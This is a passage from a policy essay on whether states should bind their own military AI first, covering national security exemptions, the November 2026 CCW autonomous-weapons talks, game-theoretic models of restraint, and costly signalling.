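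This is strong evidence that an inspection treaty needs domestic law to work, and an AI treaty that let inspectors into data centres would probably need it too. It is much weaker evidence that the law has to come first. More than 100 countries had joined the convention before Congress passed the American law, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that claim. But those countries had other evidence of American intentions, because Congress had ordered the destruction of the country's unitary chemical weapons, which are filled with ready-made poison, in 1985.

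### Copied exemptions

The American law also contained exemptions, and a fourth argument for states binding themselves first is that other states may copy exemptions. A state that has exempted itself from part of an agreement will find it awkward to object when others do the same. Each copied exemption weakens the agreement further, so a state that wants others bound has to bind itself first.

Tucker identifies three exemptions. The president could refuse an inspection on national security grounds, inspectors could not send chemical samples abroad for analysis, and the United States had to declare fewer sites, and open fewer to routine inspection, than the treaty envisaged. While Congress was still debating the law, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that other countries would exploit such loopholes,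 which would "backfire" on American security.

Three years later, Tucker reported that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the exemptions. Tucker added that if Iran used the same excuse to block an inspection, Washington "would be in a weak position to criticize". The damage did not depend on any president using the power to refuse inspections. In the treaty's first four years, no state requested a challenge inspection, the short-notice kind the power was meant to block.

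The evidence of copying is suggestive but thin. Taking steps toward an exemption is not the same as adopting one, and Russia had its own reasons. Smithson noted that before the American law passed, Moscow already wanted to keep inspectors out of former weapons plants it had converted to civilian use. Many countries have similar exclusions for AI, which could be the result of copying, but could equally exist because every defence ministry wants the same freedom.

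### Rights at home and credibility abroad

Most criticism of national security exclusions in AI law comes from civil society groups and mainly concerns what governments do to people within their own borders. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* objected to a "two-tiered approach" in President Biden's AI policy, which largely exempted national security agencies, including parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Its examples include secret algorithms that single out travellers for extra checks and face recognition used without adequate testing. It called for the same baseline rules across the government, with narrow and transparent exceptions.

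European groups made a similar case while the AI Act was in draft. In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a position paper endorsed by Access Now and other digital rights groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that governments could "resuscitate" banned systems by using them for national security. It proposed judging each exemption by whether it was strictly necessary and proportionate. It also argued that nobody can define in advance which technologies will be used exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware sold to governments for security work, which some of them used against journalists and dissidents.

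These are good arguments for protecting citizens, but they don't show that a state must bind itself first to make credible international agreements. A government could respect its citizens' privacy and still build an AI weapon it had promised not to build. A repressive government could keep an arms control agreement because it feared the consequences of breaking it.

One part of the civil society case does apply to international agreements. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes how Spain's government cited national security when it refused to release the source code of a system that decided who got help with electricity bills. The Spanish Supreme Court ordered the code's release in 2025. Serbia's government gave the same reason for withholding an algorithm used in social services. If governments interpret national security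 this broadly at home, other states have grounds to worry about a treaty that lets each party decide what the term covers.

Laws passed for domestic reasons can also reassure other countries. *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) summarises a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct mass surveillance at home or kill with autonomous weapons without human involvement. Its stated reasons are accountability and constitutional rights. Slotkin told MeriTalk that limits on AI should start "at the Pentagon", while insisting that America must win the AI race. A rival would care little about the surveillance ban but might value the other two, whatever the senator's motives.

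### Can a state simply repeal its own limits?

One objection is that a legislature can repeal any limit it passes. Those who think states must bind themselves first can reply that repeal is public and takes time. A rival that sees a repeal coming can prepare for it, so the first state would gain less by breaking its promise.

The reply works better for statutes than for executive policy. Hegseth changed the terms for AI suppliers with a single instruction, and in June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Neither change needed a vote. Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put the directive's requirement of human judgement into law and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang thought its passage through Congress was uncertain, and the House version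 left more to the Pentagon. If such a law passed, a later president would need votes in both chambers to repeal it.

Statutes can last. The provision that lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection, U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998), was still law in January 2026, although Tucker had called for its repeal 25 years earlier. But this example also shows that legislative inertia protects exemptions as well as limits. And repeal is slow only if the legislature can resist the executive. In China, where the Communist Party controls both, a repeal might be public but would probably be quick.

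A government that can waive a law may not need to repeal it. Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive the limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions were strict, but conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if determined to. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require Congress to vote before the Pentagon could field a fully autonomous weapon. Such a vote would give a rival much the same warning as a repeal, whereas a waiver might be disclosed only in a report to Congress that foreign governments never see.

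## The case for separate rules for military AI

The bills from Slotkin and Gillibrand would regulate the Pentagon through defence law and keep the exemption in the civilian AI rules. Defenders of separate military rules accept this arrangement. They argue that an exemption clause determines which law covers an army's AI, not how strict that law is, so a state that exempts its army can still be credible if other rules limit what the army does. Exemptions may even help international agreements, because some governments will sign a treaty only if it excludes their armies.

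### Which law suits an army?

The legal version of this argument, found in Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act, is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. Much of that law is the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, call off attacks likely to do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. These duties apply regardless of the technology, so an army that fails to check whether its target is a hospital breaks the law even if an algorithm, rather than a scout, picked the target.

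The AI Act is mostly a product safety law. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to reduce the dangers to people's health, safety and rights, which makes sense for software that screens job applicants but not for a missile. If the EU only deleted the military exclusion, it would soon need so many exceptions for weapons that it would end up with a separate military law anyway.

The argument is weaker for intelligence agencies. The recital justifies the national security exemption by the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already apply to it. International law has few rules on peacetime spying, so the "other law" is mainly domestic, and foreign governments may not be able to read it.

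Even for armies, the law of armed conflict does not cover some of what rivals fear. It regulates how armies fight, so it would not stop a state from training a powerful model that it had promised not to train. It also does not expressly require that a human decide whether to launch an operation, which is what Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on. Enforcement is also weak. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined it.

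### Limits on the EU's powers

The EU also had less choice about excluding military AI than critics sometimes imply. Its founding treaties leave national security solely to each member state, so a regulation telling armies how to use AI would have faced a serious legal challenge.

If the law forces honest and dishonest governments alike to keep a military exclusion, a rival can't tell from the exclusion which kind of government it is facing.

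But the limit on the EU's powers justifies only the EU's own exemption for military AI. France and Germany can pass laws on their own armies' use of AI, and no treaty required South Korea or the United States to exempt theirs.

### The duty to review new weapons

Defenders can also point to a legal duty that applies long before a war starts. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In this respect the military rules are stricter than the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, which largely leave out research and development. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

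Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. A review may stop an honest government from fielding an unlawful weapon by mistake, but it gives a rival almost no evidence that it did. A review also applies only existing law, so it can't add limits that the law lacks.

AI makes it harder to say what a state has to review. In September 2026, a group of government experts described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery could do without. The new wording could cover any sensor or analysis tool that can supply information to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have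 to review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended this. Until this is settled, a government could review either its whole targeting network or only the drone at the end of it and claim to have met its obligation.

### Secrecy and signatures

Armies have better reasons for secrecy than most public bodies. If a government published test results for a system that recognises tanks, an enemy could learn which camouflage defeats it. The AI Act requires suppliers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, and an air force could hardly register its target-recognition software there.

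This argument supports using classified files and security-cleared inspectors, but not exempting military AI from all limits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is public, although many of the weapons it covers are secret. A government can therefore publish its rules while keeping its systems secret. But it can't easily show a rival that it follows those rules, and moving them from civilian to military law doesn't make this easier.

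A more practical argument is that exemptions may persuade more states to join. Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed the Council of Europe convention, which has exclusions for defence and national security. Nobody can prove which of them would have refused a broader text, but Israel and the United States voted in October 2026 against a call merely to start negotiating on autonomous weapons. They would probably not have signed a convention that restricted such weapons.

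Those extra signatures have some value, because governments that cooperate on civilian AI may get used to reporting to each other and agree on what their terms mean. But excluding military AI to gain signatures only helps a state that fears another's army if a second agreement covers military AI, so the case for exclusions depends heavily on whether separate military negotiations produce rules.

### Declarations on military AI

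The track has produced several texts, none of them binding. The United States proposed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and launched a revised version with other governments that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states undertake to review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their service lives, and keep the ability to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The February draft also included a provision for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out, even though the declaration is voluntary.

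A series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began the same year. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a short call to action. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

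The A Coruña declaration's 20 principles were modest. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and called on governments to share information about their oversight where national security allowed. Support may have fallen because the texts had become more concrete, or because the Trump administration was warier of international commitments than its predecessor. Either way, governments accepted less in this forum, although the defenders' argument implies that they will accept more once a forum deals with military AI separately.

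The United Nations has moved even more slowly. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, and a year later it called for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The UN's new AI panel and dialogue exclude military matters. The exchanges partly fill that gap, but they are for discussion, not for adopting rules.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

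Governments have come closest to negotiating binding rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols covers one type of weapon and binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons. The parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). They decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

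The parties' expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2016. In 2023 the parties asked it to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let the group work on content without deciding whether the result would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later.

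日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, describes the text the experts adopted on September 4, 2026. Under the text, states should use autonomous weapons only under responsible human command, with suitable limits on target types and on the area and length of the operation, and should be able to deactivate them where feasible. Responsibility for their use cannot pass to a machine. The text does not count a system as autonomous if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve would therefore probably not be covered, nor would most military AI that isn't part of a weapon.

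The next step was for the parties' Review Conference, in Geneva from November 16 to 20, to decide what to do with the text. Governments arrived with very different plans, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the outcome:

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
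| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

There are two different counts of the supporters. On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument, without specifying that it had to be binding. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Swissinfo report excerpted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the number at nearly 100.

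Russia and the United States led the opposition, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel. Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said it was "premature" to develop restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The United States argued in its working paper that governments could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

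The last of these claims is awkward for defenders of separate rules. Their case relies on the law of armed conflict, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, the organisation most closely associated with that law, thinks it needs additions. The committee wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't predict. It told the conference that the experts had only restated general principles and had not agreed on any prohibitions.

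Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the closed talks, although it relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, and Løvold is a critic of the outcome. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". Supporters of a treaty made concessions overnight, first offering an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, then, by 2 a.m., one "including prohibitions and restrictions" with its legal force undecided. Russia still objected, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the proposal, and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb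 to AFP (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The final document does not identify the states that objected.

Under their mandate, the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" setting out how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. They will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. They will meet in March and again in August and September 2027, brief the parties that November, and report in 2028. The report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

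So 2028 is the deadline for a recommendation, not a rule. The experts have to agree on it by consensus, the parties have to adopt any protocol by consensus, and governments then have to ratify it. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward", which is fair compared with the 2023 one, since the experts can now write an instrument and not just its elements. But the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and its assessment seems to better describe the position of a government that wants protection from a rival's weapons.

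The talks in Geneva overlapped with the meeting in Shenzhen. On the day Bessent announced the limit on military AI, American diplomats were resisting a binding treaty on weapons that can attack without human intervention. The two positions are compatible if Washington accepts the limit and objects only to making it legally binding. But a government that announces a limit but won't sign it can still change its mind, and a rival has to allow for that.

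### Would civilian AI law have helped?

Defenders of separate rules can reply that exemption clauses caused none of this. Governments disagree about substantive questions, such as whether autonomous weapons endanger or protect civilians, and the consensus rule lets a small minority block an agreement. Even if the AI Act had covered every army in Europe, Russia would have refused to negotiate in Geneva.

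This explanation of the delay is convincing. The vote in October shows the effect of the consensus rule, since 163 governments could pass a resolution over five objections in New York, but one or two of the objectors were enough to block the word "negotiate" in Geneva. Løvold concludes that supporters will have to look for a treaty elsewhere. They could probably get one, but it would bind only the countries that joined. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan could end up bound by a protocol that did not restrict the weapons of China, North Korea and Russia.

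The reply gives weaker support to the claim that exemptions leave credibility intact. That claim assumes that other rules govern what civilian law leaves out. Where those rules are missing or voluntary, other states lack the assurance that binding rules would give them, whoever is to blame for the gap. The consensus rule applies only to the treaty, so a government that wants binding limits on autonomous weapons can write them into its own defence law without Russia's consent. The most likely reason to hesitate is that its army would then follow rules that its rivals' armies did not.

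## The case that only reciprocal limits count

A government that hesitates for this reason can wait to limit its own AI until its rivals limit theirs. On this view, a state's domestic rules, including exemption clauses, hardly matter to its rivals.

Allen and West, in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, warned that leaving China and Russia out of negotiations would create a situation in which democracies are "self-constrained but adversaries are not". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly objected that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). At the A Coruña summit, Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they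 wanted responsible restrictions but not ones that would put them behind their adversaries (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, doubted that even joint promises would help. In 2021 it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). But NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* also urged the government to develop ways to verify future agreements, so the commission mainly objected to promises that nobody could check.

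Arms control scholars Lamberth and Scharre base a similar view on the historical record. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that states keep to limits mostly because they fear rivals will respond to a breach by breaching the limits too, and that whether an agreement is legally binding matters little. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare" and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

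Those cases come from wartime, when an enemy's breach can kill people within days, so they are weaker evidence about limits that states adopt in peacetime. Morrow also found that democracies' domestic institutions made them somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had broken the rules, which counts against the view that domestic rules don't matter.

### Two games

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain some military use of AI, without knowing what the other will do. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs might look like this, with State A's payoff first in each pair:

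| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A does not** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts the limit, A gets 3 by adopting it too and 5 by not adopting it. If B doesn't adopt it, A gets 0 by adopting it and 1 by not adopting it. A does better without the limit either way, and so does B. Neither adopts it, so each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both adopted it. If A adopts the limit alone, its payoff falls from 1 to 0 while B's rises from 1 to 5.

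In a prisoner's dilemma, B can trust A completely and still exploit it. The more certain B is that A will restrain itself, the more certain B is of getting a payoff of 5 by defecting. A state in this position therefore gains nothing by making an unconditional promise more believable, and it would be a mistake to repeal an exemption clause merely to reassure a rival.

A could instead promise to restrain itself only if B did. If that promise were binding, B would get 3 by restraining itself and 1 otherwise, so it would restrain itself. But B has to believe that A would keep the promise, even though A could then get 5 by cheating. A state that insists on reciprocity therefore still has to show that it can control its own agencies, and domestic law may help it do so. This is the main weakness in the claim that domestic rules are irrelevant.

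Repeated dealings can partly replace a binding promise. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes reciprocity as a direct path to cooperation when states interact repeatedly, and stresses that they must be able to tell cooperation from defection. Suppose each state restrains itself until it sees the other cheat, and then never does so again. Suppose also that, compared with continued mutual restraint, a cheating state gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating then doesn't pay if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. If a state can hide its cheating for one extra round, it gains 2 twice before the other side reacts, and the chance of another round has to be at least 71% to make cheating unprofitable.

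An assurance game has different payoffs:

| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state that cheats on a restrained rival now gets 3, less than the 4 it would get by also showing restraint. Its only reason to cheat is the risk of getting 0 if it shows restraint and its rival does not. This game is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they all cooperate to trap a stag. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied both games to relations between states in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

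In an assurance game, each state's choice depends heavily on what it believes about the other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. A can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from not restraining, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. If A puts the chance at 50%, it won't restrain, because it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 otherwise. If B then adopts a domestic limit and A raises its estimate to 75%, A will restrain, because it now expects 3 instead of 2.75. B's first move has raised both states' payoffs from 2 to 4. But if B's limit exempts its army, A may not raise its estimate at all.

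Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that states need less confidence in each other when mutual restraint is worth more to them. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4 in this example, A would restrain itself whenever the chance that the other state would do the same was above 22%.

### Which game are governments playing?

A government in a prisoner's dilemma should wait for its rivals, while a government in an assurance game may gain by going first. The dispute about self-binding is therefore partly about payoffs. Both games leave out additional rivals and partial limits, among other things, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that they are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate. But they help distinguish between uses of AI, because Jervis's conditions for cooperation include little harm from being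 exploited and little gain from exploiting others, and both vary by use.

**Targeting** is probably closest to a prisoner's dilemma where speed decides the outcome, as in air defence, because the faster side would want to keep its advantage. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) attributes some of the deadlock over defining autonomous weapons to the fear of giving an enemy an advantage. The argument doesn't extend to every rule about targeting, because an army has its own reasons to test whether a weapon can tell the army's tanks from the enemy's.

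Domestic surveillance is hardly a contest between states, so a government that wants to limit it has no reason to wait for a rival to do the same. But a state that gives up spying abroad loses information while its rival goes on collecting it.

**Nuclear command** looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. NSCAI wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. It called the problem "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but reasoned that countries would have less incentive to automate their own systems if they were confident that others weren't doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence wouldn't reduce the incentive.

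Training frontier models, the most capable AI systems, is the hardest case to classify because its classification depends on how dangerous governments think the models are. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone necessarily becomes less secure. That result depends largely on the formula's omission of any disaster that harms both sides.

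Roussel and colleagues include such a disaster. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of it. The cost of that disaster is measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of | Pausing pays whatever the rival does at a cost of |
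|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefits, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game, where they pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. Above the higher threshold, each would pause alone. If the race is winner-takes-all and uncertainty is low, a government that thinks losing control would be as bad as winning would be good should race. One that thinks it would be five times as bad should look for a partner to pause with, and one that thinks it would be ten times as bad should pause alone. Two governments could therefore agree about the technology and still disagree about whether to pause, because they differ on how bad losing control would be compared with how good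 winning would be.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of two AI firms, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, and the risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would want to leave on its own. When the risk is intermediate, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer one. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

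There may also be no dilemma. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players get 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely but only 1 each if both are careful. Without the risk of disaster, they would gain nothing from an agreement to be careful. Mutual care becomes the better outcome only when the risk that unsafe players can accumulate exceeds about 13%. If governments think the risk is below the equivalent threshold for them, they will have little interest in binding themselves or in a treaty offer.

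The Trump administration seems to treat these uses differently, seeing a shared interest with China in who starts a war but a competition over who builds the best models. When Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding in an interview, he also said that American AI labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne). Soon after the September summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

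### Between acting alone and waiting

A state that is unsure which game it is in can make its restraint conditional. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed one way to do this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a small concession, carries it out on the promised date and invites its rival to respond with one of its own. If the rival does, the state takes a larger step. If the rival exploits the concession, the state responds in kind but leaves the offer open. Throughout, it keeps enough force to defend itself.

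With AI, a government might announce that it would let foreign observers watch tests of one air-defence system, and offer to include a second if its rival did the same. Small steps reduce the loss if the rival doesn't reciprocate. If the states in the prisoner's dilemma above split their limit into ten equal parts, the one that went first would risk 0.1 instead of 1, and would see the other's response before risking more.

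But a state that plans to cheat can match any step small enough to be safe, so early replies reveal little about its intentions. Some limits are also hard to split into small steps. A state that pauses halfway through training a powerful model to see what its rival does gives up some of its lead, and if one more training run could be decisive, the last step may carry most of the risk. Software concessions are also easy to reverse. Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could update a system as soon as inspectors had left.

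Another option is a domestic limit that lapses if a rival does not observe it too. In 1992 the US Congress banned American nuclear tests after September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. An equivalent AI law could require human approval for certain attacks until the president certified that a named rival had dropped the same requirement. The law would give the state some protection against being exploited for long, and its rival would know that cheating might bring only a temporary advantage.

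The weak point of a reciprocal limit is the trigger that releases a country from it. A secret breach wouldn't set it off, but a breach by a country the limit wasn't mainly aimed at might. The American ban on nuclear testing lapsed in 1998 because India tested, although Russia and China had stopped by then. The United States chose not to resume testing, but a government looking for an excuse could have done so. Accidents can be just as damaging. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could similarly be mistaken for a deliberate breach.

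A conditional limit also gives a state a reason to prepare to break it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, on the condition that it would no longer bind them if another country violated it. To be able to retaliate, a state needed gas of its own. Similarly, an army that planned to drop human approval as soon as its rival did would have to build and test autonomous systems in advance, and the rival might take this as evidence that the army intended to cheat.

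Finally, states can write a treaty that enters into force only when named countries have joined. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires a set number of ratifications but doesn't name any countries, so it could take effect without a party's main rivals. A treaty on military AI could instead require China, Russia and the United States to ratify before it took effect, so that none of them would be bound before the others.

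The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto much like the one Russia and the United States used in Geneva. By the end of 2023, nine of them, including China, Russia and the United States, either had not ratified it or had withdrawn their ratification, and the treaty has never taken effect. Every reluctant government can point to another one that hasn't joined. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* recommends nearly the opposite for the REAIM summits, where middle powers would go ahead regardless of how far the United States and China take part. This would suit countries that mainly want to coordinate with each other, but it offers less to a country that fears the Russian army.

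### Limits that pay even without a rival

Some limits serve a state whatever its rival does, which is the best reply to those who would always wait for reciprocity. Human control of nuclear launch is the most plausible example. If software mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and launched a response, it would bring a real nuclear attack on the country it was meant to protect. A rival that automated its own launches would make an accidental war more likely, and automating a second arsenal would add to that danger. If that is right, restraint is the better choice whether or not the rival does the same, and the state has no reason to wait for a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre list a 2022 American statement on human control over nuclear weapons, which Washington issued without a matching promise from Beijing or Moscow.

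A government that fears that a first strike could kill its leaders before they can respond may want a system that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union built one, known as Perimeter, although it reportedly kept some human officers in the process. NSCAI acknowledged that leaders might also trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement was unlikely to remove that motive. The argument that human control serves a state's own interest is therefore stronger for a state with missile submarines hidden at sea, which can wait for a human decision, than for one whose few launchers an enemy could destroy in an hour.

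Where the argument does hold, verification matters less. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably couldn't observe whether a state was keeping AI out of its nuclear command system. The adversary could still believe a promise to do so if the state had no reason to break it, which would make *g* zero or negative in the earlier inequality. But because the state gives up nothing by keeping such a promise, keeping it gives a rival little evidence that the state would also keep a promise to slow down its targeting or stop training a model.

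## Does unilateral restraint change what rivals believe?

A rival can learn more from restraint that requires a state to give something up. Political scientists call this a costly signal, an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would be less willing to take it. A government that limits its own army's AI before anyone else does may be trying to send such a signal. Whether it succeeds depends on whether a government with other intentions would have made the same sacrifice, and on whether the rival can see that this government has made it.

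### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make a statement costly. Tying hands means making a future breach more expensive, usually because voters or other governments would punish it. Sinking costs means paying now, whatever happens afterwards, as a government partly does when it mobilises troops. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in two respects, when the state pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. Combining the two gives four kinds of cost:

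| Kind of cost | When does the state pay? | Does its later conduct matter? | Example of a state limiting its own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A president promises on television that AI will never launch an attack without human approval, and Congress makes this law |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | An army scraps a finished autonomous targeting system and writes off the money |
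| Installment cost | Later | No | A defence ministry signs a ten-year contract, with no way out, for staff to review AI-assisted strikes |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | A government deposits AI chips with a neutral country, which returns them if the government does not train a certain kind of model |

Most real actions combine several kinds of cost. Scrapping the targeting system wastes money and also leaves the army without one until it can build another. Installment costs can create their own commitment problem, because a state that has promised to keep paying may stop. For example, a parliament that funds human reviewers this year can cut them next year. Quek notes that such a signal may therefore need tied hands to support it.

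Exemption clauses matter most for tying hands, because an AI law that exempts the army does nothing to tie the army's hands.

In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

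| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made a low-cost signal more believable than a free one. With the other three types of cost, the low-cost signal was slightly less believable, though the differences could be due to chance. A half-hearted gesture may suggest that a state is unwilling to make a serious one. If the same is true of promises, a government that limits one minor AI system may not reassure its rivals.

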